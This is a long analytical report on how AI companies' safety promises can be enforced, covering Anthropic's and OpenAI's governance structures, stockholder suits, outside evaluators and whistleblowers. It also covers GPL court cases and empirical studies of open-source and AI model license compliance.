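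The oldest objection to the trust is that others can overrule it. Before the share sale, large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the thresholds in the earlier charter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement became public only with the October filing, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identified it among the exhibits.

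Mowshowitz reads that filing as now allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor. This is better in one respect than letting outside investors overrule the trust, because investors might want the company to break a promise that was costing them money. But the founders run the company that made the promise, and many employees own ordinary shares that would also gain value if the company broke it.

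### The OpenAI Foundation

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use its power over the company by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the directors hurt investors and also set back the mission they were protecting, because the people most concerned about safety ended up leaving.

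Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. It later spun off its ice cream business.

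Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's trust, at least under its earlier terms, because investors could abolish it. He expects trustees who can be removed to limit how hard they push the company. That may well make the arrangement more stable, but it also makes the trustees likely to give way when a promise becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs them to enforce it.

Altman's 2023 dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safety promise. The directors said only that he had not been consistently candid with them, and a law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that they dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it could have pointed to a clear breach of a published rule. Still, the episode showed that employees can defeat a board's formal powers by threatening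 to quit.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appointing all of its directors. Because the nonprofit is a charity, the restructuring needed the acquiescence of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. To get it, OpenAI gave several undertakings:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
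- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

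On paper, these terms are stronger than Anthropic's because the committee can stop a particular model, while Anthropic's trustees can only replace directors. The first undertaking also rules out trading safety against profit, which a public benefit corporation can ordinarily do.

The weak point is who serves on these bodies. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried says Altman selected the current board. When the restructuring took effect, three of the safety committee's four members were company directors. As guardians of the charity, they would decide whether to block a release they might have supported as directors of the business. The committee works largely in private, so outsiders would struggle to tell how often it has objected.

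The attorneys general partly make up for this, because they promised nothing to OpenAI's customers, do not answer to its board, and can go to court to protect a charity's purpose. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask them to relax the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares, but OpenAI would at least have to persuade a public official. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack does not appear to rely on the 2025 undertakings, although the Foundation is a defendant.

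### Suing over the mission

Calling a company a public benefit corporation gives the public no right to sue it. Under Delaware law, its directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance. For a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2% of the shares.

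Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. Now a small fund or a group of activists could meet the $2 million threshold with about 22,500 shares, at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reports for 20 November. The trust, with its single share, would probably not qualify.

Such a suit would be hard to win. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. There is very little case law on the balancing duty. It would be hard to fault a director who considered the risks of a release and decided that it would benefit humanity, even if the release broke the company's own policy.

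Stockholders may have more success enforcing the duty of every Delaware corporation's directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes and settled for $237.5 million.

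An AI company whose board never discussed dangerous models could face the same claim. The board committees promised in the White House Accord would help a company answer it, but they would also create a record. If a committee ignored an auditor's warning, stockholders could demand the minutes. Any money from such a suit would go to the company, not to anyone the model harmed.

Elon Musk tried to enforce a much vaguer promise. He helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed a commitment to develop AI for humanity and not for private gain. His main claim at trial was breach of a charitable trust, which allowed him to argue that donations made for a particular purpose had bound OpenAI to that purpose.

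The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 because his claims came too late. It did not decide that founding promises are unenforceable, so a donor who sued sooner might fare better. But the deadline is a serious obstacle when a company departs from its mission gradually, because the first changes may be too small to prove a breach and time may run out before supporters have stronger evidence. The trial also brought out evidence the public would not otherwise have heard, including testimony from former directors that Altman had misled them.

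### What outside testers can do

METR, a nonprofit in California, tests how well AI models can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks without help. It has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models before release, at public expense, which makes them more independent than an auditor paid by the company.

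Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, which can vary a lot between models. For OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, METR had about three weeks and could not see the model's internal reasoning. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI let METR see the reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that its other published reports had not needed such approval.

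A tester who sees enough to discover that a company broke a promise may need the company's permission to describe the breach. Testers with less access can publish freely but may miss it. The company can also decline to invite a critical tester back. The best protection is probably a contract, signed before the work starts, that lets the company remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the tester's report, but not conclusions.

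A reviewer can disagree with a company in public, as METR did in October 2025 when it published its own review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticized some of the reasoning. Mowshowitz's summary of the share filing suggests that Anthropic will go further and let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. None of these reviewers can hold back a model. They can only inform a board, a regulator or the public, any of which might do so.

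### Employees who speak up

Staff have exposed several broken or neglected promises, including two breaches that no outsider could have seen. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. The following May, *Fortune* reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

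Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to forfeit about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

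California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

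The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a product engineer who happened to discover a skipped test. California's general whistleblower law would often help, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and breaking an SB 53 framework is such a violation. But breaking a purely voluntary promise usually does not violate the law, so an employee who reported that a company had ignored the White House Accord might have no protection.

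SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes a story to a journalist, though most of the disclosures about OpenAI reached the public that way. An employee who goes to the attorney general may be safer, but has no guarantee that the office will act or that anyone else will learn of the breach.

### When the company chooses its own enforcer

Whether a company can remove an enforcer after an unwelcome decision matters more than whether it chose the enforcer. Presidents appoint judges who rule against them, and companies choose auditors who sometimes refuse to approve their accounts. These examples weaken one argument made by critics of internal governance, that a company cannot enforce a promise against itself because it picks the enforcer. They do not address the critics' other argument, that the company can change the enforcer's powers.

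Anthropic's trustees do fairly well on this test because they choose one another and own no stock. But the founders can block a change in the seventh board seat and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power but is less independent of the business. Its main advantage is that two attorneys general have a say if OpenAI wants to weaken it.

A company that can amend its safety policy can ask its trustees or directors to approve a weaker rule instead of defying or dismissing them. They may agree for respectable reasons, such as a rival's release or a shortage of money for research. None of the bodies described here has a duty to punish a breach of a safety policy, and outsiders cannot make them act.

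Internal governance therefore enforces commitments only where someone independent of management can both stop a release and block changes to the rules. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, though most of its members were also company directors when it gained that power. Anthropic could let its trustees block changes by requiring their consent before the company weakens its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it could let them publish their reasons when they refuse.

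## What the courts have done with open-source licenses

Since 2004, courts in Germany, the United States and France have enforced open-source licenses for programmers whose code a company had copied. These programmers get their powers from copyright law, and the company can neither dismiss them nor rewrite their license, whereas trustees and safety committees get their powers from the company they are meant to restrain. US courts have not yet settled whether a customer can also enforce an open-source license.

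### Permission with conditions

Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program without its owner's permission. The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit, wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to give everyone that permission in advance, on conditions. The second version, GPLv2, dates from 1991 and still covers Linux, the core of the operating system in most routers and many televisions.

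A company that sells a device containing a GPLv2 program usually ships the executable, which machines can run but people can hardly read. It must then include either the source code, which programmers write and edit, or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to give the source to anyone who asks.

The company doesn't have to accept the license, but nothing else gives it permission to distribute the program. Under GPLv2, that permission ends automatically when the company breaks the conditions. Any copies it sells after that are illegal, and the copyright owner can ask a court to stop the sales.

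A company that breaks the GPL loses the permission it needs under copyright law to sell its product. AI safety promises have no such legal requirement behind them. A company generally doesn't need permission to release a model, so it loses none by breaking its own safety policy.

### The first judgments

Harald Welte was one of netfilter's main authors. Netfilter is the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In 2004 he sought an injunction against the German branch of Sitecom, which was selling a wireless router containing netfilter without supplying the source code or the text of the GPL. A Munich court granted the injunction in April and upheld it in May. It found the GPL's conditions valid under German law and held that Sitecom had lost its permission to distribute netfilter by breaking them. Sitecom could keep distributing netfilter only if it complied.

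*Welte v. Sitecom* was probably the first judgment anywhere to enforce the GPL. Welte also ran gpl-violations.org, a project that pursued other companies, mostly out of court. By mid-2006 it had counted 100 finished cases.

Two developers of BusyBox, a set of small utilities found in many devices, filed the first American lawsuit over the GPL in September 2007, according to FOSS Force (2025). The defendant, Monsoon Multimedia, settled within weeks. It agreed to publish the source code, appoint an officer to oversee its compliance, notify earlier customers of their rights, and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Verizon and others ended similarly.

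In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, joined one of the BusyBox authors in suing 14 companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. Most settled. Westinghouse Digital Electronics stopped participating in the case, and in 2010 a federal judge in New York ordered it to stop distributing BusyBox, pay $90,000 in damages and nearly $48,000 in legal costs, and hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The remedy was severe, but the ruling is weak precedent because nobody had argued the other side.

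The leading American decision concerns software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published the software under the Artistic License, an open-source license that is not copyleft. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without naming the authors or describing its changes, both of which the license required. Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement. Katzer replied that he had at most broken a contract, which would have left Jacobsen trying to prove a financial loss on software he gave away.

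Whether breaking an open-source license infringes copyright depends on whether its terms are conditions or covenants. A company that ignores a condition infringes copyright, because its permission to use the software depends on meeting that condition. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the license terms at issue were conditions. As Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023) explains, one reason was that the license granted its rights "provided that" users met the terms, a phrase that usually signals a condition under California law. GPLv2 uses the same phrase.

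When the case returned to the trial judge, Jacobsen still did not get a preliminary injunction, because he had too little evidence of the harm he would suffer without one. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

### What an owner has to prove

A license is harder to enforce when the program has thousands of authors. Christoph Hellwig, a longtime Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 with funding from the Software Freedom Conservancy. VMware's main product ran Linux driver code alongside its own closed core. Hellwig argued that the two made up a single work, so VMware had to publish the source of both.

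The Hamburg court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding that question. Hellwig had not shown precisely which protected parts of Linux were his own work and where VMware used them. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. By then VMware was removing the Linux driver code from its product, for reasons it said were unrelated to the lawsuit.

Artifex, a California company, did not have this problem because it owned the rights to Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and similar files. Customers could use Ghostscript free under the GPL or pay for a commercial license. According to Artifex, the South Korean software company Hancom built Ghostscript into its office programs without following the GPL or paying. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let Artifex sue for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement. The court could use the price of the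 commercial license to estimate Artifex's loss. The companies settled before there was a final judgment on the claims.

The French cooperative Entr'Ouvert made a similar double offer for Lasso, a library that lets people log in to several services at once. The telecoms company Orange used Lasso in a system it built for a government website, and Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. French courts at first held that the cooperative could sue only for breach of contract. The country's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed Entr'Ouvert's copyright. The damages included €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm.

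Both companies also sold commercial licenses to their open-source code, so a judge could use the price of a license to calculate damages for a breach. Nobody sells exemptions from an AI company's safety policy, so a court would have no such price to use when valuing a skipped safety test.

### A buyer sues Vizio

Until recently, copyright holders had brought all the American cases over GPLv2, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) notes. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio as one of its customers.

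The Conservancy first received complaints about Vizio in 2012, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk about the case. In April 2018 it bought a Vizio television and found Linux and other GPL programs in it, but no source code and no offer to provide any. It wrote to Vizio that August. Over the following years Vizio tried six times to supply the source code, but the Conservancy considered each attempt inadequate (PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*).

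The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio for breach of contract in a California state court. It argued that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers can enforce it as third-party beneficiaries. Its *Current Status of Vizio Case* stresses that the Conservancy asked only for the source code, not money.

Vizio first defended itself with the reasoning of *Jacobsen*. It argued that if supplying the source is a condition of a copyright license, then a company that fails to supply it infringes copyright, and copyright law preempts a state contract claim. Only an owner can sue for infringement, so the case would have ended if this argument had succeeded.

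A federal judge rejected Vizio's defense in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court. The judge found that the promise to supply source code was an "extra element" beyond the rights copyright provides, as LWN reported. Copyright lets owners forbid copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code. The state judge, Sandy Leal, also rejected Vizio's defense in December 2023.

The 2023 rulings did not settle whether the GPL gives buyers a right to sue, although heise online's *TV Software* reported that they had, in the buyers' favor. In March 2024, Judge Leal refused to decide the question without a trial (Orange County Superior Court, *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc*, 2024).

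Vizio disputed only whether lawsuits by buyers would fit what the parties to the license reasonably expected. It did not dispute that the GPL benefits buyers, or that this was one of the license's main purposes. The license does not address the question of buyers' lawsuits, and Vizio's best evidence came from supporters of copyleft. The Free Software Foundation had said on its website that only copyright holders, or people they had assigned their rights to, could enforce the license. Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy had said much the same in 2012.

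The Conservancy replied that these comments were not part of the license and came long after it, and that the court could not presume that everyone bound by the license had read and relied on them. Leal thought the comments still put the matter in doubt. A drafter's remarks about who can enforce a document, even ones made years after it was written, may therefore count against outsiders who try to enforce it. Companies that describe their AI pledges as voluntary are creating the same kind of evidence.

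The Conservancy's second argument did not depend on what the drafters had meant. Vizio's televisions have a menu that offers source code on request, and one of the Conservancy's employees had asked for it through customer support. The Conservancy said that it had accepted Vizio's offer by making this request, which created a contract directly between them. In an August 2025 brief, Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was making this claim for the first time, just before trial.

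On 4 December 2025 Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio had to give the Conservancy the source code for the television it had bought (Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025)). California judges issue tentative rulings before a hearing to tell the parties which way they are leaning, and can change their minds afterwards. Leal still saw a factual dispute over third-party rights in this one, according to an extract in the online discussion *Is the contract restricted to the buyers* (pizza, 2026).

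### The ruling on reinstallation

Vizio won a narrower point on 23 December 2025, when Leal ruled that GPLv2 does not oblige it to help people install modified software on its televisions while making sure the televisions still work properly. GPLv2 defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation", but in Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) she read the phrase in the context of the whole license. Vizio must still let people obtain the code, change it and use it in other programs.

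The Software Freedom Conservancy responded that nobody had ever claimed otherwise. Its *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) compared the television to a Windows laptop, whose owner does not expect Microsoft Word to keep working after replacing Windows with Linux. The Conservancy still wanted the installation scripts and did not accept that the ruling excused Vizio from supplying them.

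The ruling makes it harder for buyers to check that a company has complied. Manufacturers can lock a device so that it runs only software they have approved. As heise online points out, the owner of a locked television who receives some source code may have no way to tell whether the television runs that code. Readers of an AI company's published test results are in a similar position if they cannot test the model themselves.

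Programmers have used GPLv2 since 1991, and its drafters tried hard to make it precise. If a company and its customers can still disagree about what "installation" covers, we should expect worse disagreements over phrases such as "appropriate safeguards".

### Where the case stands

On 17 February 2026 Leal sent both of the Conservancy's arguments to trial. The third-party claim depended partly on disputed evidence about the intent of the license. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* that, on the direct offer, the parties disagreed about who had asked for the source code and when.

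The trial has been delayed repeatedly. It was due to start on 12 January 2026, but an older case needed more of the judge's time (Kühn 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). Software Freedom Conservancy later listed it for 10 to 19 August (Torque News, *TV open source trial could shape whether car owners can demand dashboard*). In early December, the Conservancy still described the case as ongoing and gave the trial date only as "late 2026". No verdict was on record more than five years after it sued.

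If the Conservancy won on the third-party claim, buyers of other products, such as routers, phones and cars, could demand source code without first finding a programmer willing to sue, although a trial court's decision would not bind other courts. A win on the direct offer would mainly help customers who had asked a company for the code it offered. Baker Botts doubts that the Conservancy could easily prove a financial loss even if it won, so an order to hand over the code is a more likely remedy than damages.

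The second claim may be more useful for enforcing AI companies' promises. An offer to do something for whoever asks can become a contract when somebody accepts it, unlike a pledge to the public. If an AI company offered to send its safety test results to any customer who requested them, a customer who asked and got nothing might have a claim like the Conservancy's. A court would still have to find that the company had meant to make a binding offer and had received something in return.

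### Why owners seldom sue

Copyright owners do not have to fight over standing as the Conservancy has, but they rarely sue either, partly because lawsuits can be slow and expensive. Entr'Ouvert waited almost 13 years for its damages, and few volunteer programmers could afford even a short lawsuit. Hellwig, who lost, needed a charity's money to bring his case.

The likely damages are often small, because an owner who charges nothing for a program has no lost sales to claim. American law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, however many copies the company sold, but usually only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began. An injunction can hurt a company much more, but it does not cover the owner's legal fees.

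Many developers also work for companies that use Linux, or hope that a company now breaking the license will one day contribute code, so they would rather not sue. In 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation turned this attitude into principles for enforcing the GPL. Under these principles, enforcers should aim for compliance and never put money first. They should check the facts carefully, approach the company in private, and go to court only as a last resort.

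Under the principles, a company may decide that it can ignore the license until someone writes to it, because it can usually settle the matter then by publishing the code it should have published earlier. Defenders of the principles would answer that many breaches are accidental, and that a company which expects a lawsuit over every mistake may avoid copyleft software altogether.

### The McHardy suits

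Patrick McHardy, a former leader of netfilter's core team, put money first when he enforced his copyright. In the 2010s he pursued dozens of companies in Germany over breaches of the GPL. He typically began by warning a company about a fairly small breach and asking it to sign an undertaking, common in German practice, to pay a penalty for any further breach. If he later found one, he could demand the penalty without proving any loss, because the company had agreed to pay it.

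Many of these companies had broken the license, but McHardy's demands alarmed other Linux developers, who feared that companies would come to see Linux as a legal risk. Netfilter's core team suspended him in 2016. In 2018 he withdrew a case in Cologne after the judges expressed doubts about it. Under a 2022 settlement with the netfilter team, any enforcement over its code, including of penalties under the old undertakings, requires a majority vote of the active core developers.

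The wider group of Linux developers responded in October 2017 with the Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement, which more than 100 of them signed. GPLv2 gives violators no grace period, so the signatories adopted the gentler rule from GPLv3, which lets a first-time violator keep its license if it fixes the problem within 30 days of being notified. Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM made a similar commitment the next month.

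The developers' statement was a public promise that no law required, but they bound themselves to it in a few paragraphs by wording it as an additional permission under their license. If one of them sued a company too soon, the company could cite the statement in its defense. AI companies cannot do exactly the same, because their safety policies do not license anything to the public, but they could write comparable terms into their contracts with customers.

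McHardy's campaign is also a warning against letting anyone sue over a broken promise. Lawyers similarly used California's Unfair Competition Law to demand settlements from small businesses over minor violations, which was a large part of the case for the 2004 limits on private suits. A law that let anyone sue an AI company over its safety policy might attract people who look for missing paperwork and ignore dangerous models. The netfilter settlement suggests one compromise, in which outsiders can enforce a rule but no single person can do so for profit.

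### What a few lawsuits achieved

The lawsuits made some defendants comply. Monsoon agreed in a settlement to publish its source code, and Sitecom could not lawfully keep distributing netfilter without meeting the GPL's terms.

Public pressure led to a much bigger success, OpenWrt, which lets owners replace the software on their routers, though people sometimes credit litigation. The Software Freedom Conservancy rightly cites OpenWrt as an example of what GPLv2 has done for buyers. The project grew out of code for the Linksys WRT54G, a popular router. In 2003 programmers noticed that the router ran Linux, complained publicly, and got help from the Free Software Foundation. Linksys, which the network equipment maker Cisco had just bought, released the source that year, and OpenWrt began in early 2004.

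No lawsuit produced that release. Linksys released the code before the Munich court ruled in Welte's favor, and the Free Software Foundation sued Cisco only in December 2008, over later products. OpenWrt is therefore evidence that a company may obey an open-source license before anyone has won a case over it, but not that a company would obey if nobody could sue, because Cisco's lawyers knew that copyright owners can.

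The lawsuits also led some companies to put someone in charge of compliance. Monsoon agreed to appoint a compliance officer, as did Actiontec, which made the routers in the Verizon case. In its 2009 settlement, Cisco agreed to appoint a director to oversee Linksys's compliance and to make a donation to the Foundation. These appointments were terms of the settlements, so the lawsuits almost certainly caused them.

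The lawsuits' influence on companies that nobody sued is much harder to judge. Many large technology companies now have staff who track open-source code and its licenses. Fear of being sued as Westinghouse was may be one reason, and FOSS Force argues that courts have now tested these licenses enough to make the outcome of such cases fairly predictable. But customers also write license compliance into their contracts, buyers of software companies check for it before a purchase, and engineers need to know which components have security flaws. These reasons grew more important as open-source software spread, so companies might have hired many of the same people even if the BusyBox developers had never gone to court.

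## How often open-source and AI model licenses are obeyed when nobody sues

Owners of open-source code can sue over a broken license but rarely do, so these licenses offer a lot of evidence about how people treat an unenforced rule. Researchers have checked millions of projects and report violation rates from about 1% to more than 70%. The rates vary mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. Lawyers who advise on software licenses tend to think breaches are common, and one surveyed for *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024) described "rampant non-compliance in the field".

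### Conflicts between packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) compared the licenses of more than 9.3 million packages in five registries with the licenses of the packages they used, based on data from 2010 to 2025. A link between two packages was counted as consistent if the package's own license was at least as restrictive as that of the package it relied on. About 83% of links were consistent in Cargo, the registry for the language Rust, but only 54% in PyPI, 53% in Maven, 48% in npm and 41% in conda-forge.

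This does not mean that half of all packages break a license. In npm, Maven and Cargo, the most common mismatch was a package under the MIT License that used a package under the Apache License. Both licenses are permissive, which means they allow almost any use if people keep certain notices. The Apache License has a few more conditions, but a programmer can usually meet the conditions of both, and the Apache package keeps its own license when an MIT package uses it. The researchers warn that a package with a more permissive license than the one it uses is not always in violation.

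Other researchers got a much lower figure for PyPI, finding licenses with conflicting terms in 7% of package releases, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). In 61% of those cases, the conflict came from an indirect dependency, a package used by another package, which the programmer may never have looked at. The same overview reports that LiDetector, a tool that reads license texts automatically, found incompatibilities in more than 72% of 1,846 projects. The 7% is probably closest to the share that a copyright owner could complain about.

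### Copied code and devices

Programmers also copy files straight into their own projects, which leaves no record in a registry. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, looked for such copying in World of Code, a database that covers nearly all public open-source projects. They found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects, each with different owners, where one project contained at least one file that the other had published first. Based on the two projects' licenses, they classed 39.4% of the pairs as at risk of noncompliance.

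That figure includes copying from projects that had no license, which may well infringe copyright but doesn't break any license terms. The finding that copying is hard to detect may be more useful. Jahanshahi and colleagues sampled about 57,000 high-risk pairs that shared at least ten files. A tool that checks only the packages a project declares would have found 2.43% of them.

Many programmers copy from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose license requires them to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. *Stack Overflow: A Code Laundering Platform?* (2017) compared posts on the site with the code of 399 Android apps and found 232 exact copies of posted snippets in the apps, as well as 1,226 posts that seemed to reuse code from the apps. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) gives the study's total as 1,279 potential license violations. Ignorance of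 the license probably explains much of this. In *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), 74 of the 87 users surveyed did not know which license applied to the code they copied, and 62% never credited the post.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for companies that sell devices. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) draws on 34,136 firmware images, which are copies of the software built into routers, cameras and other equipment. The researchers flagged 2,478 commercial images as potential violations of the GPL or the AGPL, a closely related copyleft license. That is 9% of the commercial images, but most commercial images came from TSmart, a supplier of simple smart-home devices. Without TSmart's images, the share is 38%.

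Even these are only potential violations. About 70% of the flagged images came from four manufacturers that have public download sites for source code, but the researchers could not find the code for some products there. GPLv2 also lets a company offer the code on request instead of posting it, so the researchers asked the manufacturers, except TSmart, for the source code of some of their firmware. None replied, which is better evidence of noncompliance than a missing download.

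### Terms lost between datasets and applications

An AI application may depend on a model, which depends on the datasets its developers trained it on, and each can have its own license. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licenses along this chain in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and found 136,375 projects that load the more popular models.

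Restrictive terms mostly disappeared between dataset and model, and between model and application. Only 20.7% of the models trained on datasets with non-commercial licenses had a non-commercial license themselves, and 6.7% of the applications built on models with such licenses did. Many AI models have licenses written specially for AI, which often restrict harmful uses. Only 0.4% of the applications built on those models had a license of that type, and nearly all the rest used permissive ones.

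Jewitt and colleagues concluded that 35.5% of the links from models to applications violated the model's license. They checked the same links against two older sets of rules on license compatibility and got very different rates.

| Link | Rules by Jewitt and colleagues | European Commission's rules | Rules from a 2024 academic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
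| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The older rules give low figures partly because they do not cover the special AI licenses. Applications that replaced one of those licenses with a permissive one account for 85% of the violations between models and applications. The other violations make up about 5% of the links.

Those applications may not have broken the license. The researchers identified them by finding code that loads a model by name, and such programs often download the model from Hugging Face when they run instead of including a copy. AI licenses commonly require people to pass on the terms when they distribute the model or a product containing it. A programmer who publishes only the loading code can argue that this duty does not apply and that the permissive license covers only their own code. Still, someone who sees only the permissive license may never learn that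 the model has restrictions.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts in 52% of 68,778 such chains. That figure too includes combinations of the MIT and Apache licenses, as well as links where one side had no license, so the rate of real breaches is probably much lower.

Fine-tuned models are better evidence, because developers who publish one are usually distributing an altered version of someone else's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. The license had changed in 15% of cases, usually to a less restrictive one. For example, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, but developers often relabeled their versions with the MIT or Apache license. The paper suggests that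 pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

In a follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people meet even the light conditions of permissive licenses. They assembled 124,278 chains of datasets, models and applications and examined those in which every component was labeled with a permissive license. Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% did not include the text of the license they named. This omission is usually allowed, since the owner of a model does not need a license to publish it. But it makes compliance harder for anyone who reuses the model, because the notice they need to pass on is missing.

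Jewitt and colleagues also looked at the few datasets and models with complete notices. The model kept the dataset's copyright notice in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links, and the application kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links, or 5.75%. As before, the second figure may understate compliance, because an application that contains no copy of the model may not need to include its notice.

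### Whether the threat of a lawsuit matters

A good test of enforcement would compare two similar license terms, one that owners often sue to enforce and one that they never do. None of these researchers made that comparison, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much compliance would rise if lawsuits were common or fall if they were impossible.

The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues allows a rough comparison between licenses with different records of lawsuits. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL have the longest record, and 25.3% of applications built on copyleft models also had a copyleft license, compared with 0.4% for special AI licenses. The 25.3% is also about four times copyleft's share of all licenses found in the applications. Fear of a lawsuit could explain some of the difference. But programmers have also known the GPL for decades, and those who believe in sharing code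 may choose both copyleft models and copyleft licenses for their own work.

Convenience affects whether people comply. In the 2026 study, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both the license text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. The licenses and the owners' rights to sue were the same. The researchers note that GitHub projects conventionally include a license file, while Hugging Face users normally select a license as a label on the model's description page. A website's design may therefore affect this kind of compliance more than the law does.

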